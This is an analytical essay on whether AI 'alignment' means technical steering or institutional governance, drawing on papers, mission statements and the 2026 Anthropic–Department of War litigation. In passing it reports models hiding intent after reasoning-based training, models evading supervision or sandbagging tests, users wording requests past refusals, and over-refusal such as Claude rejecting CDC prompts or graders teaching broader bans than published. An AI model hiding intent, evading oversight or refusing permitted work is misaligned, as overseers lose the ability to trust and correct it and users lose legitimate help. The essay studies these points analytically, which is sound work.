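Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion still assumed one person and one AI agent. The normative part of alignment, which covers what rules a system should follow, goes well beyond that assumption but is narrower than institutional governance. It doesn't settle who may buy the system or who can stop its release, and a society could choose excellent principles without giving anyone the power to enforce them.

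### Governance as a stage of alignment

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, describes alignment as a cycle that includes governance. In "forward alignment", developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In "backward alignment", people test the trained system, govern its development and use, and revise the requirements for the next round of training. Governments, companies and third parties such as auditors take part. The survey includes them because tests cannot reproduce all the complications of the real world, so something has to deal with the failures that tests miss.

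This describes the bookkeeping case well. The company's release committee withdraws the model that deleted entries and uses the incident to set a new requirement for the next model. The ministry's surveillance is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues say that malicious use might not count as an alignment failure, since the system is doing what its user intends. Yet their governance chapter discusses how unevenly countries share the benefits of AI, which is even further from any system's behaviour. They seem to have included governance for more than one reason, and they acknowledge a "gradual blurring of boundaries" between alignment and broader AI safety.

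Another study reached a similar classification to the survey's. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues analysed the alignment literature and found five clusters of work, one of which was AI governance. This is good evidence of how people use the word "alignment", though it doesn't show whether that usage is a good one.

### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

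*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the most developed argument that alignment is a question of governance. LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, begins with the economics of delegation. A principal, such as a company's owners, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager. The manager may want different things from the owners, but economists think the deeper problem is that the owners lack information, because with full information they could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish manager serve them.

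They usually lack it, for three reasons. They may not be able to see what the manager does (moral hazard) or know before hiring what the manager is like (adverse selection). Even if they see that the manager has broken the agreement, they may be unable to prove it in court (non-verifiability). LaCroix finds similar problems in AI. For example, a developer cannot observe everything a system learns, and a customer buys a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

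From this he derives three axes along which alignment can fail: the objective that people give a system, the information they have about it, and the principals whose interests count. His example is predictive policing. Such a system is meant to reduce crime, but future crimes cannot be observed, so developers train it on records of past arrests, which largely reflect where the police have patrolled. The system sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. This is a fault in the objective. The residents also know little about how the system works, and they have the least power to correct it.

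Improving one of these need not improve the others. An accurate forecast would still leave the residents without a say. Consulting them could make the objective harder to specify, because they may want different things from the police and from one another. LaCroix therefore thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, rather than simply whether it is aligned. A forecast might be good enough for a police chief deciding where to send patrols but not nearly good enough for someone the police stop every week.

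He assigns different institutions to the three axes. Regulators, standards bodies and liability rules can shape objectives. Audits and incident reports can spread information more evenly. Public consultation and representation can change whose interests count. He thinks Gabriel's division of alignment into technical and normative problems leaves out secrecy and unequal power, because both parts concern the objective. A fair procedure for choosing values would not be enough, because the system might still pursue a poor substitute for them and people might be unable to tell.

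LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. His example of an easy case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because its goal is precise and few people disagree about it. He presents this expectation as a structural claim, not a theorem. It is plausible, although a general system could also get better at working out what different people want.

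LaCroix's argument about principals is the strongest of the three. An engineer could not learn from the policing software alone how much weight the residents' interests deserve. The argument about information is less convincing. If a bookkeeping model keeps honest accounts but no auditor can confirm it, LaCroix would count this as a failure of alignment, whereas under Krueger's "assurance problem" it is a failure to find out whether the model is aligned. Krueger's description seems better because it separates a fault in the model from ignorance about the model, though the customer needs an auditor under either description.

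### Aligning the institutions too

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest proposal, which is to align AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value. Its main example is a person who wants meaningful connection with others. A recommendation system records that wish as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. Each level can serve the one above it perfectly without serving the person's original wish.

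Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how systems represent values. A record of someone's choices does not show whether they came from a deep commitment or an addiction. Written principles work better but leave conflicts unresolved. For example, a model told to be helpful still has to work out what that means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people care about, why, and how their values relate to one another.

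In one existing method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who first cited the Bible later said that she should have chances to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen. This is encouraging, but the participants had little to lose by accepting the result. People might be less willing to call a procedure fair if it could close their business or raise their taxes.

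The proposal for markets is more ambitious. An AI intermediary would buy services for thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much each customer's life improved, by that customer's own standards. This is a stronger idea than better records alone. The delivery company could know exactly what the residents value and still choose plan A, but an intermediary that controls the money gives suppliers a reason to act on what they know. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

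### Needed as well, or part of the meaning

These writers claim that AI needs governance as well as steering, and also that governance is part of what alignment means. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the first could be true without the second, just as safe roads need both good brakes and speed limits even though a speed limit is not part of a brake.

LaCroix takes the more modest position when he writes that alignment is a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone" and that his account complements technical work. But he also calls governance the "primary medium" of alignment, which is much closer to a definition. The other texts give institutions different roles.

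| Source | What institutions do | Place of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Balwit | Make operators take account of harm to others | A means of achieving alignment |
| Gabriel | Choose fair principles for systems to follow | The source of the standard |
| Ji and colleagues | Deal with failures that tests miss, and revise the requirements | A stage in the process |
| LaCroix | Settle objectives, access to information and whose interests count | The main activity |
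| Edelman and colleagues | Serve what people value, as AI systems should | One of the things to align |

The arguments show that governance is needed. In the delivery example, a charge makes plan B the company's best choice, which no improvement to the planner's obedience can do. A company that cared enough about the residents would choose B anyway, but a city can't count on that. Christiano could accept every number in the example. He would say that the planner is aligned with the company, the company is harming the residents, and the city should act.

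These arguments don't establish that the meaning of "alignment" includes institutions. Korinek and Balwit don't need that claim. They widen the set of people whose goals count, but social alignment is still a property of what a system does, and governance is how a society obtains it. Similarly, in Gabriel's case, institutions can set the standards a system must meet without being part of its alignment, just as a council can write a building code without being part of the bridge an engineer designs to comply with it.

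Governance is part of the meaning of "alignment" only when a writer describes alignment as a process that includes governance, or applies the word to organisations as well as machines. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) does the first. Based on a literature review, it defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. This definition is acceptable, and economists were comparing the goals of managers and owners long before modern AI. But a person can accept all the evidence that AI needs governance and still not use the word this way.

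One argument that comes closer to supporting the definition is that nobody can say whether a system is aligned until someone has chosen whom it should be aligned with, and this choice is political. Defenders of the narrow view already accept this, but they can add that the choice is separate from aligning the system, just as choosing a destination is separate from driving well.

### A concept that covers everything

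The main objection to the broad view is that a concept covering every good outcome is too broad to guide research. A team that has to make a model follow its operator's intentions can list and count the ways the model fails. If the team instead has to align AI and society with what people value, it could study neural networks, tax law or school exams, and it could not use the goal to decide where to start.

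Edelman and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about "sociotechnical alignment", the usual name for work that considers AI systems together with their social setting. They warn that it could become an "umbrella term" that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research in this area, found that it concentrates on technical aspects and safety constraints, and that researchers often did not specify what kind of values a system should follow, or whose. So the research is not yet much broader, despite the broader name. The concept may be at fault, or it may be that most of the researchers trained as engineers.

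Even researchers who accept a broad definition of alignment may study only part of it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adopts the division into forward and backward alignment, but covers only forward methods and leaves out the social side "to keep the analysis focused". This is sensible for a single paper. If most papers do the same, however, the field will count governance as part of alignment only in the introductions to its papers.

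Edelman and colleagues reply with a list of research questions in five areas, from personal assistants to democratic regulation. One is how to tell whether an assistant is helping a user think through a moral choice or subtly manipulating them. Another is whether the interview method can work with larger and more diverse populations. Researchers could start on either question now. But the questions come mostly from the theory of thick values, and someone who rejects that theory would get little help from the goal of aligning everything with what people value.

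LaCroix's three axes help a city with a faulty policing system see whether it needs to improve its data, bring in an outside auditor or give residents a vote. They are less useful for deciding which of many faulty systems to study first.

A better reply is that the broad view does not have to cover every good outcome. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe results, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best values for a whole society. Korinek and Balwit's standard is also limited, because a system fails it only by contradicting a ranking that people generally share. An underfunded school is a bad outcome, but it isn't a failure of social alignment unless an AI system contributed to it. The objection applies most strongly to full-stack alignment, because it has no such limit. One of its examples is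 a school system that pursues test scores at the expense of creativity, which can happen without AI.

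## Whether one word or one mission should cover both

Christiano uses "alignment" for what a system is trying to do, and LaCroix uses it for a problem of governance. If an organisation puts the word in its mission statement, readers have to guess which meaning it intends. Some writers would therefore replace the word with separate terms or stop using it. Others defend broad wording, at least in a mission, because it has uses that precise wording lacks.

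### Six problems with one name

The AI Objectives Institute ran into this difficulty while working out its mission. Grietzer's essay for the institute lists six "alignment problems". Three concern takeover, task performance and long-term outcomes. The other three are making a system's reasoning understandable, protecting people's ability to direct their own lives, and teaching an AI agent a human utility function, meaning a complete ranking of outcomes by how much people value them.

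Grietzer objects that people can use the shared word without saying how they think the six are related. Many mainstream AI researchers, for example, count making AI more reliable at set tasks as alignment work. Researchers who worry about a takeover dismiss the same work as an attempt to make AI more capable under the name of safety. To make progress, both groups would have to explain how they think reliability affects the risk of a takeover.

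The essay's main example is a view Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, after work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in the late 2010s. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or wants to take over, so teaching it human values would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future. Grietzer replies that people can be considerate to their friends without knowing everything they care about, so a full grasp of human values may not be necessary. It may not be sufficient either, because a system could understand what people value without caring about it. The comparison is loose, since friends rarely have as much power as an advanced AI might. Still, the word "alignment" had made it seem true by definition that good values lead to a good future, and that claim needs an argument.

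The institute declined to add "institutional alignment" to its list and its mission because the phrase suggests that designing good institutions means getting people to carry out an already settled utility function. It preferred the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges institutions by what people are actually able to do and be. A court, for example, can be good because people with opposed aims can settle a dispute there without needing a common aim. Edelman and colleagues, who do apply "alignment" to institutions, could answer that their records of what people value are much richer than a utility function.

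When a reader asked how avoiding a takeover differs from protecting people's agency, the reply was that the list only roughly distinguishes different research tastes. The list is good evidence that the word covers too much, but it does not yet provide a vocabulary that could replace the word.

### Aimability and goalcraft

A simpler proposal is to replace "alignment" with two words: "aimability", for getting a system to pursue a given goal, and "goalcraft", for choosing the goal. Supporters argue that using a single word draws researchers towards aimability, where they can improve a score and publish the result, while the choice of goals has no name.

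The new terms describe the interior ministry's surveillance model well, since it is highly aimable and its goal is bad, but they describe institutional governance less well. Suppose a bookkeeping model has an excellent goal and pursues it reliably. Someone still has to decide whether a court may accept its accounts as evidence and who pays when they are wrong. An organisation could promise both aimability and goalcraft without taking on either decision. The proposal also assumes that a method of aiming works equally well for any goal. Grietzer doubts this, because a goal that is easy to convey with one training method may be almost impossible to convey with another.

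New words can lose their precision too. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, researchers invented the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem of building a system that people could safely trust to act for them. AI researchers later also used the word for training language models to follow instructions. The essay adds that all the resulting confusions make the situation seem better than it is. "Aimable" could also become ambiguous, since a company might use it for a model that customers can direct or for one that only the company can direct.

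An easier remedy is to keep the word and say each time what is aligned with what. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, recommends a standard taxonomy and ranks the idea ninth for cost-effectiveness. It gives the example that "alignment" can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society.

### Whether anyone can solve it

The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that alignment is not the sort of thing people can solve, partly because they disagree over whose wishes should count and partly because people and AI systems both keep changing. People who live alongside advanced AI would have to keep adjusting, as parents and married couples do.

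One reader replied that a system competent at managing and negotiating would count as a solution, but somebody would still have to decide on whose behalf it negotiates. The reader also thought that such a system would have to beat its rivals, including humans, and conceded that many people consider this a bad goal.

The argument works much better against the broad meaning of alignment than the narrow one. Making AI go well for everyone has no end point, whereas a team could finish getting a given version of a bookkeeping model to report every entry it deletes, within a stated error rate, and publish the figures.

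*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even if every AI system were aligned, a society full of them might not be safe, because alignment does not generally carry over from one level of organisation to the next. For example, two delivery companies might each have a route planner that picks the fastest road, as its owner wants. If both planners send their fleets down the same road at eight in the morning, the road jams and neither fleet can move. The paper recommends investing now in making institutions and societies more resilient, rather than waiting for a solution that may never come.

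### When one kind of alignment sets back another

The meanings of "alignment" can also conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment by what people want to align and with what. The three concepts lead to different verdicts on the ministry's model.

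| Concept | What people want to align | With what | The ministry's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developer's intentions | Aligned, if the developer meant it to obey |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in the settings where people use them | An outside moral standard | Misaligned |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of very advanced AI | Aims that do not lead to a takeover | Aligned, unless it has hidden aims |

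One of their examples is the effort to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome this, but someone worried about an AI takeover might object because the same improvements make a model more competent. A model that understands its situation better could be better at evading supervision or hiding its abilities during a test.

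Nobody has yet shown how large this possible conflict is, and Jha and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments. A model could get better at medical facts without learning anything about the people who test it. There is more evidence for another of their examples, in which developers train a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. This makes the model look better behaved, but the paper cites OpenAI research from 2025 on how this training can cause a model "to hide its intent" while some of the bad behaviour continues.

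Jha and colleagues accept that some alignment work, such as filtering a model's training data, serves all three aims, but they have found no argument that alignment work does so in general. For the same reason, they think it is premature to unify research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which is the aim of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They also worry about regulators, because the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating the three concepts. An official who orders an alignment audit out of concern that a model might copy itself could get a test for demographic bias instead.

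These conflicts are a reason not to use one unqualified word, but splitting it into steering and governance would not reveal them. Reducing hallucinations and preventing deception are both steering, so an organisation could separate steering from governance throughout its documents and still hide a choice between two kinds of steering.

### What a mission is for

A defender of broad missions can accept nearly all of this, because a mission states a purpose and does not sort the work into kinds. A hospital that exists "to keep the people of this town healthy" employs surgeons, cleaners and accountants, and its mission covers them all without implying that they do the same work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also defines its field by purpose, so that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods.

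The paper also reports that many safety researchers would probably accept the definition, yet often treat work on some of the harms it covers as marginal, or as not safety research at all. A broad purpose evidently doesn't guarantee a broad range of work. The hospital can have such a broad mission because its departments and job titles make clear who does what.

A broad mission also makes sense because one organisation may have to do both tasks. A developer trains a model and decides whether to release it, and whoever makes that decision needs the engineers' results. If the mission mentioned only well-behaved models, the work of the staff who vet customers would seem secondary. A mission can cover both tasks without being vague. OpenAI's tax form for 2021 did so in seven words: "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology".

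### Agreeing on an abstraction

The best argument for vagueness comes from research on organisations. In a 1984 paper, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg challenged the standard advice that organisations should communicate as clearly as possible. Their members have several goals at once, some of them conflicting, and an unclear message can serve those goals better than a clear one. He called the intentional use of such messages strategic ambiguity.

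Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, explain how an ambiguous goal can unite different groups. A leader announces a goal without defining it precisely. Each group interprets the goal in its own terms, so each tends to feel an affinity with the leader. The groups agree only at a certain "level of abstraction", and none of them has had to give anything up. They can start to work together and present a united front to outsiders. If the organisation's aims change later, it can keep the old words, which gives its members a sense of continuity. Ambiguity in this sense depends on the speaker and the listeners as well as the message, so even detailed language can be ambiguous.

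At OpenAI, for example, a researcher who fears a takeover, a product manager who wants everyone to have a chatbot and a lobbyist who wants new laws could all support the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". They might not agree if they first had to define the benefit.

*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) studies such a goal over three years at a British business school. The goal was "internationalization", a word with no clear meaning there. Different groups used it sometimes to press their own interests and sometimes to accommodate others'. They never settled on one meaning, but they acted together, at least for a time. The researchers picked the school because ambiguity was likely there, so the case can show that vagueness sometimes works but not how often.

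Agreement that depends on ambiguous wording may also be temporary. Abdallah and Langley (2014), in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, studied a cultural organisation whose ambiguous plan at first let people act on their own interpretations. Over time, the plan led to internal contradiction and overextension. In a hospital merger that Cappellaro and colleagues describe, the negotiators removed details about which services each site would provide so that everyone would be comfortable signing. Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic ambiguity*, report that the ambiguity reduced conflict early on but later frustrated people who wanted to know how the hospitals would divide their resources.

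OpenAI's founders agreed on a mission in 2015, and by 2026 some of them were in court over whether it had bound them. Money and control had a lot to do with the dispute, and vague wording may have been only a minor cause, but a more precise agreement would have given the court more to base a decision on.

How much harm vagueness does also depends on the document. For *The Burden of Ambiguity*, Edenfield (2018) spent two years studying a pub that its staff and board ran as a democratic cooperative. Vague job descriptions made key posts dysfunctional and helped cause a crisis. Vague bylaws then helped the pub recover, because its members could reinterpret its goals and make the changes needed to become solvent. Edenfield concludes that the effect depends on whether a text is written for an individual or the whole group, whether its subject is concrete or abstract, and how large the organisation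 is. A mission statement is written for a whole group about something abstract, so it is one of the safer documents to leave vague, at least in a small organisation.

### Claiming success to outsiders

An employee who misreads a mission statement can ask a colleague or watch what the company does. Customers, investors and voters usually can't, and the company may benefit from their mistake.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse more requests for advice on weapons, then announces that its AI is "better aligned with humanity". Engineers take this to mean that a test score has gone up, while other people take it to mean that the technology will be good for them. If a critic points out that the model helps a ministry to watch the opposition, the developer can say that it was talking about the test. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), "alignment" suggests moral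 harmony between AI and human values in public, but researchers usually measure it with narrow proxies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which applies ideas from system safety engineering, argues that AI developers have been able to treat a system as safe merely because it meets its intended purpose.

The developer's announcement is conflation in the strict sense, and Eisenberg's theory helps explain why conflation is so easy. He listed protecting privileged positions among the uses of ambiguity. A speaker who lets the audience interpret a statement can later disown any inconvenient reading. Evans (2009), who reviewed his collected essays, notes that critics faulted him for neglecting power, and wanted him to say more about ethics.

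There is some evidence of this from other fields. Jarzabkowski and colleagues cite a study of "total quality management", a popular business method. The term was so loosely defined that people could proclaim the method a success because of one good project and overlook five that had failed. Highly ambiguous language in the responsible investment movement allowed "a false impression of progress" and hindered material changes, according to research quoted by Cappellaro and colleagues.

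The ambiguity of quality management arose with little collective intention, yet it helped the method spread around the world. Such ambiguity can also harm a company, as it did OpenAI when some press reports mistook its Mission Alignment team for technical alignment researchers.

In their review of 22 empirical studies, Selivanovskikh and colleagues identify conditions that make each effect more likely. Ambiguity helps people cooperate mainly in the early stages of a project, under leaders who consult others, and where power is fairly balanced. It helps leaders keep control where they have wide discretion, regulation is light, the public knows little and few people expect transparency. The researchers don't estimate how much each condition matters, so the conditions are only a rough guide.

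A broad mission could both help an AI developer and mislead outsiders. Researchers with rare skills can argue with their managers or leave for a competitor, so a broad mission could well hold a varied staff together while a company is young. But few outsiders can test a model thoroughly, and fewer still can trace its effects on society, so a flattering reading of the mission is hard to check. The company is probably most tempted to encourage such a reading when it is selling a product, raising money or facing new rules.

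Scholars who studied the tobacco industry's public statements considered ambiguity ethical when the audience had complete and unbiased information, and unethical when the information was partial. By that standard, "We want AI to benefit everyone" can stay broad because it states an aim. "Our latest model is more aligned" claims a result, so the developer should name the system, the standard it met and the test that showed it. A developer that thinks customers won't read that much detail can leave the claim out.

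## Whether the two can be separated in practice

A developer can describe steering and governance separately only if they are separate in its work. Christiano's division of labour assumes that they are, while LaCroix's view of alignment as a governance problem suggests that they are not. Supporters of each view can cite events from 2026.

### One model, two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had split the previous generation in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the two shared a base model,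 but that Mythos 5 dropped restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and went only to a small group of partners.

Some of these differences are access rules. A hospital's research group can use Mythos only if someone at Anthropic approves its request. Other differences are technical. If a student asks Fable for help breaking into a water company's network, a safeguard blocks the request. If the student later joins a security firm that has Mythos, the same request may get an answer without any further training of the model.

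Who may do what with a model can therefore change while the model stays fixed, which is good evidence that the two can be separated. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two more such changes to the earlier Fable 5. In one notice Anthropic announced that it had restored access to the model, and in another it announced new biology safeguards that mistakenly block substantially fewer harmless requests.

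This evidence is limited, because "the same underlying model" need not mean that every safeguard sits outside the model. A developer can train two versions of one base model to refuse different things. Safeguards also affected who could use the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this disruptive, and had given it to only a handful of organisations. Anthropic released a public version less than three months later. Better steering made wider access possible, but people at Anthropic still had to judge that the new safeguards were good enough.

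Suppose Fable receives 100,000 questions about biology in a day, and 50 of them come from people who want to make a weapon. A filter checks each question, and Anthropic can make it strict or loose.

| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked, out of 50 | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter, strict | 45 | 4,000 |
| Old filter, loose | 35 | 500 |
| Improved filter | 45 | 500 |

Loosening the old filter would let through ten more dangerous questions and 3,500 more harmless ones. No test can determine whether that is a good trade-off, because it depends on how much risk people should bear for the sake of students and researchers. That is a governance decision, even if an engineer makes it by typing a number. Building the improved filter is technical steering, and hardly anyone would object to it, since it does at least as well as either old setting at both blocking dangerous questions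 and allowing harmless ones.

An outsider may be unable to tell whether a technical change or a governance decision altered a system's behaviour. Anthropic could cut false positives by improving its filter or by loosening it, and a biologist whose questions suddenly got answers would not know which it had done.

### How a written rule becomes a refusal

Developers usually separate the two tasks on paper, writing one set of rules for the model and another for the people who use it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. Its separate usage policies cover how people should use its products, according to the passage quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*.

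A developer often enforces its usage policy through the model's behaviour. The policy may forbid customers to plan an attack, but a customer who intends to plan one will accept the policy and lie. The developer can close the account if it later finds out. A model that refuses the request enforces the ban before any harm occurs, and nobody has to identify the customer. This enforcement is patchy, since the models that Martorell and colleagues tested refused fewer than a quarter of requests to take power from someone else. But a company whose product has millions of users has few other ways to apply a rule to every request.

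*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's main rulebook for its models, contains more than a list of bans. Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company wrote the text with Claude as its main reader. Because the same institution writes the rules and trains the model to follow them, it is hard to say where governance stops and technical steering begins.

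Anthropic, for example, has made Claude refuse to help build biological weapons, as judges noted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A developer can turn a rule like this into behaviour roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens to the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Staff put it into the constitution or specification | The company's managers; legislators, if they pass a law on the subject |
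| Interpretation | Staff, or a model under their instructions, judge which sample answers comply | The training team and whoever instructs the graders |
| Training | Rewards make complying answers more likely | Engineers, through the examples and the rewards |
| Testing | Testers compare the model's behaviour with the rule | Whoever sets the pass mark and approves the release |
| Filtering | Separate software checks requests and answers | Engineers, without retraining the model |
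| Access | Some customers get a version with fewer limits | Staff who approve applications; large customers, by bargaining |
| Use | The model refuses or answers | Users, if they find wording that gets past the refusal |

Interpretation matters a great deal but gets little public attention. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a model how a virus evades the immune system, and the written rule doesn't settle whether the model should answer. If graders mark refusals as correct for this and similar questions, the model will learn a broader ban than the one the company published. Nobody with authority over the rule has to approve that change, or even know about it.

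Training also introduces errors. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it, and promises to report the differences. OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). When a model's behaviour differs from the text, the developer can retrain the model, which is steering, or rewrite the rule, which changes what counts as good behaviour. A company could therefore improve its results by rewriting the rules to require less of the model.

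Nearly everyone who can change a model's rules works for its developer, even at OpenAI, which invites public comments on the Model Spec. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz sensibly puts the question of how and when Anthropic will amend its constitution first. Because one company can rewrite it, the document is more like a staff handbook than a national constitution.

A model can also refuse a customer it should serve. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission. This arrangement was for one customer, so the public could keep the stricter version. A developer can name the CDC in a contract, but the model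 can identify a customer only from the text it receives and any information the developer has supplied.

### The limits Anthropic sought

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it obtained an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*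 (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible in surveillance. The company also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

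A better model would remove unreliable targeting, which is a fault in steering, but it would make the gap in surveillance law, a fault in governance, more serious. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose, an objection that no test result could answer. The department therefore had some reason to suspect that Anthropic would keep the limits however much Claude improved.

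The department held that the government decides which lawful uses to make of what it buys. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

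Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including non-military work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

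The government's view of who should decide has serious arguments behind it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. An elected government, unlike Anthropic, also answers to voters for how it fights. These are reasons to buy from another supplier, but they do not show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Hegseth said that he had plenty of other suppliers.

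### How control over the model became evidence

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Court of appeals in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
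| Anthropic's technical control | No special risk compared with other suppliers | Part of the evidence of risk |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, the details of Anthropic's control mattered greatly. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's second layer is weaker. Its monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. For the department, the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see the department's prompts. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut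 it down, and the department and outside cloud companies had to test any new version before it could replace the old one.

As these facts came out, the government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and had conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and discussed its refusal in public.

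The D.C. Circuit court of appeals gave much more weight to the same power to train a model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that these facts together gave the department ample support for finding a risk.

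The judges read the second incident differently. Lin described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, after which the company took no action. Lin also noted that Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. In Katsas's view, the episode left the department uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

Claude's constitution also became part of the case, because the majority cited Amodei's account of how training on high-level principles gives Claude an identity, character and values of its own. Anthropic had offered this as a reason to trust Claude, but a customer that doesn't share those values could take the same passage to mean that the product comes with someone else's judgement built in. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao had called it a "fundamental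 black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

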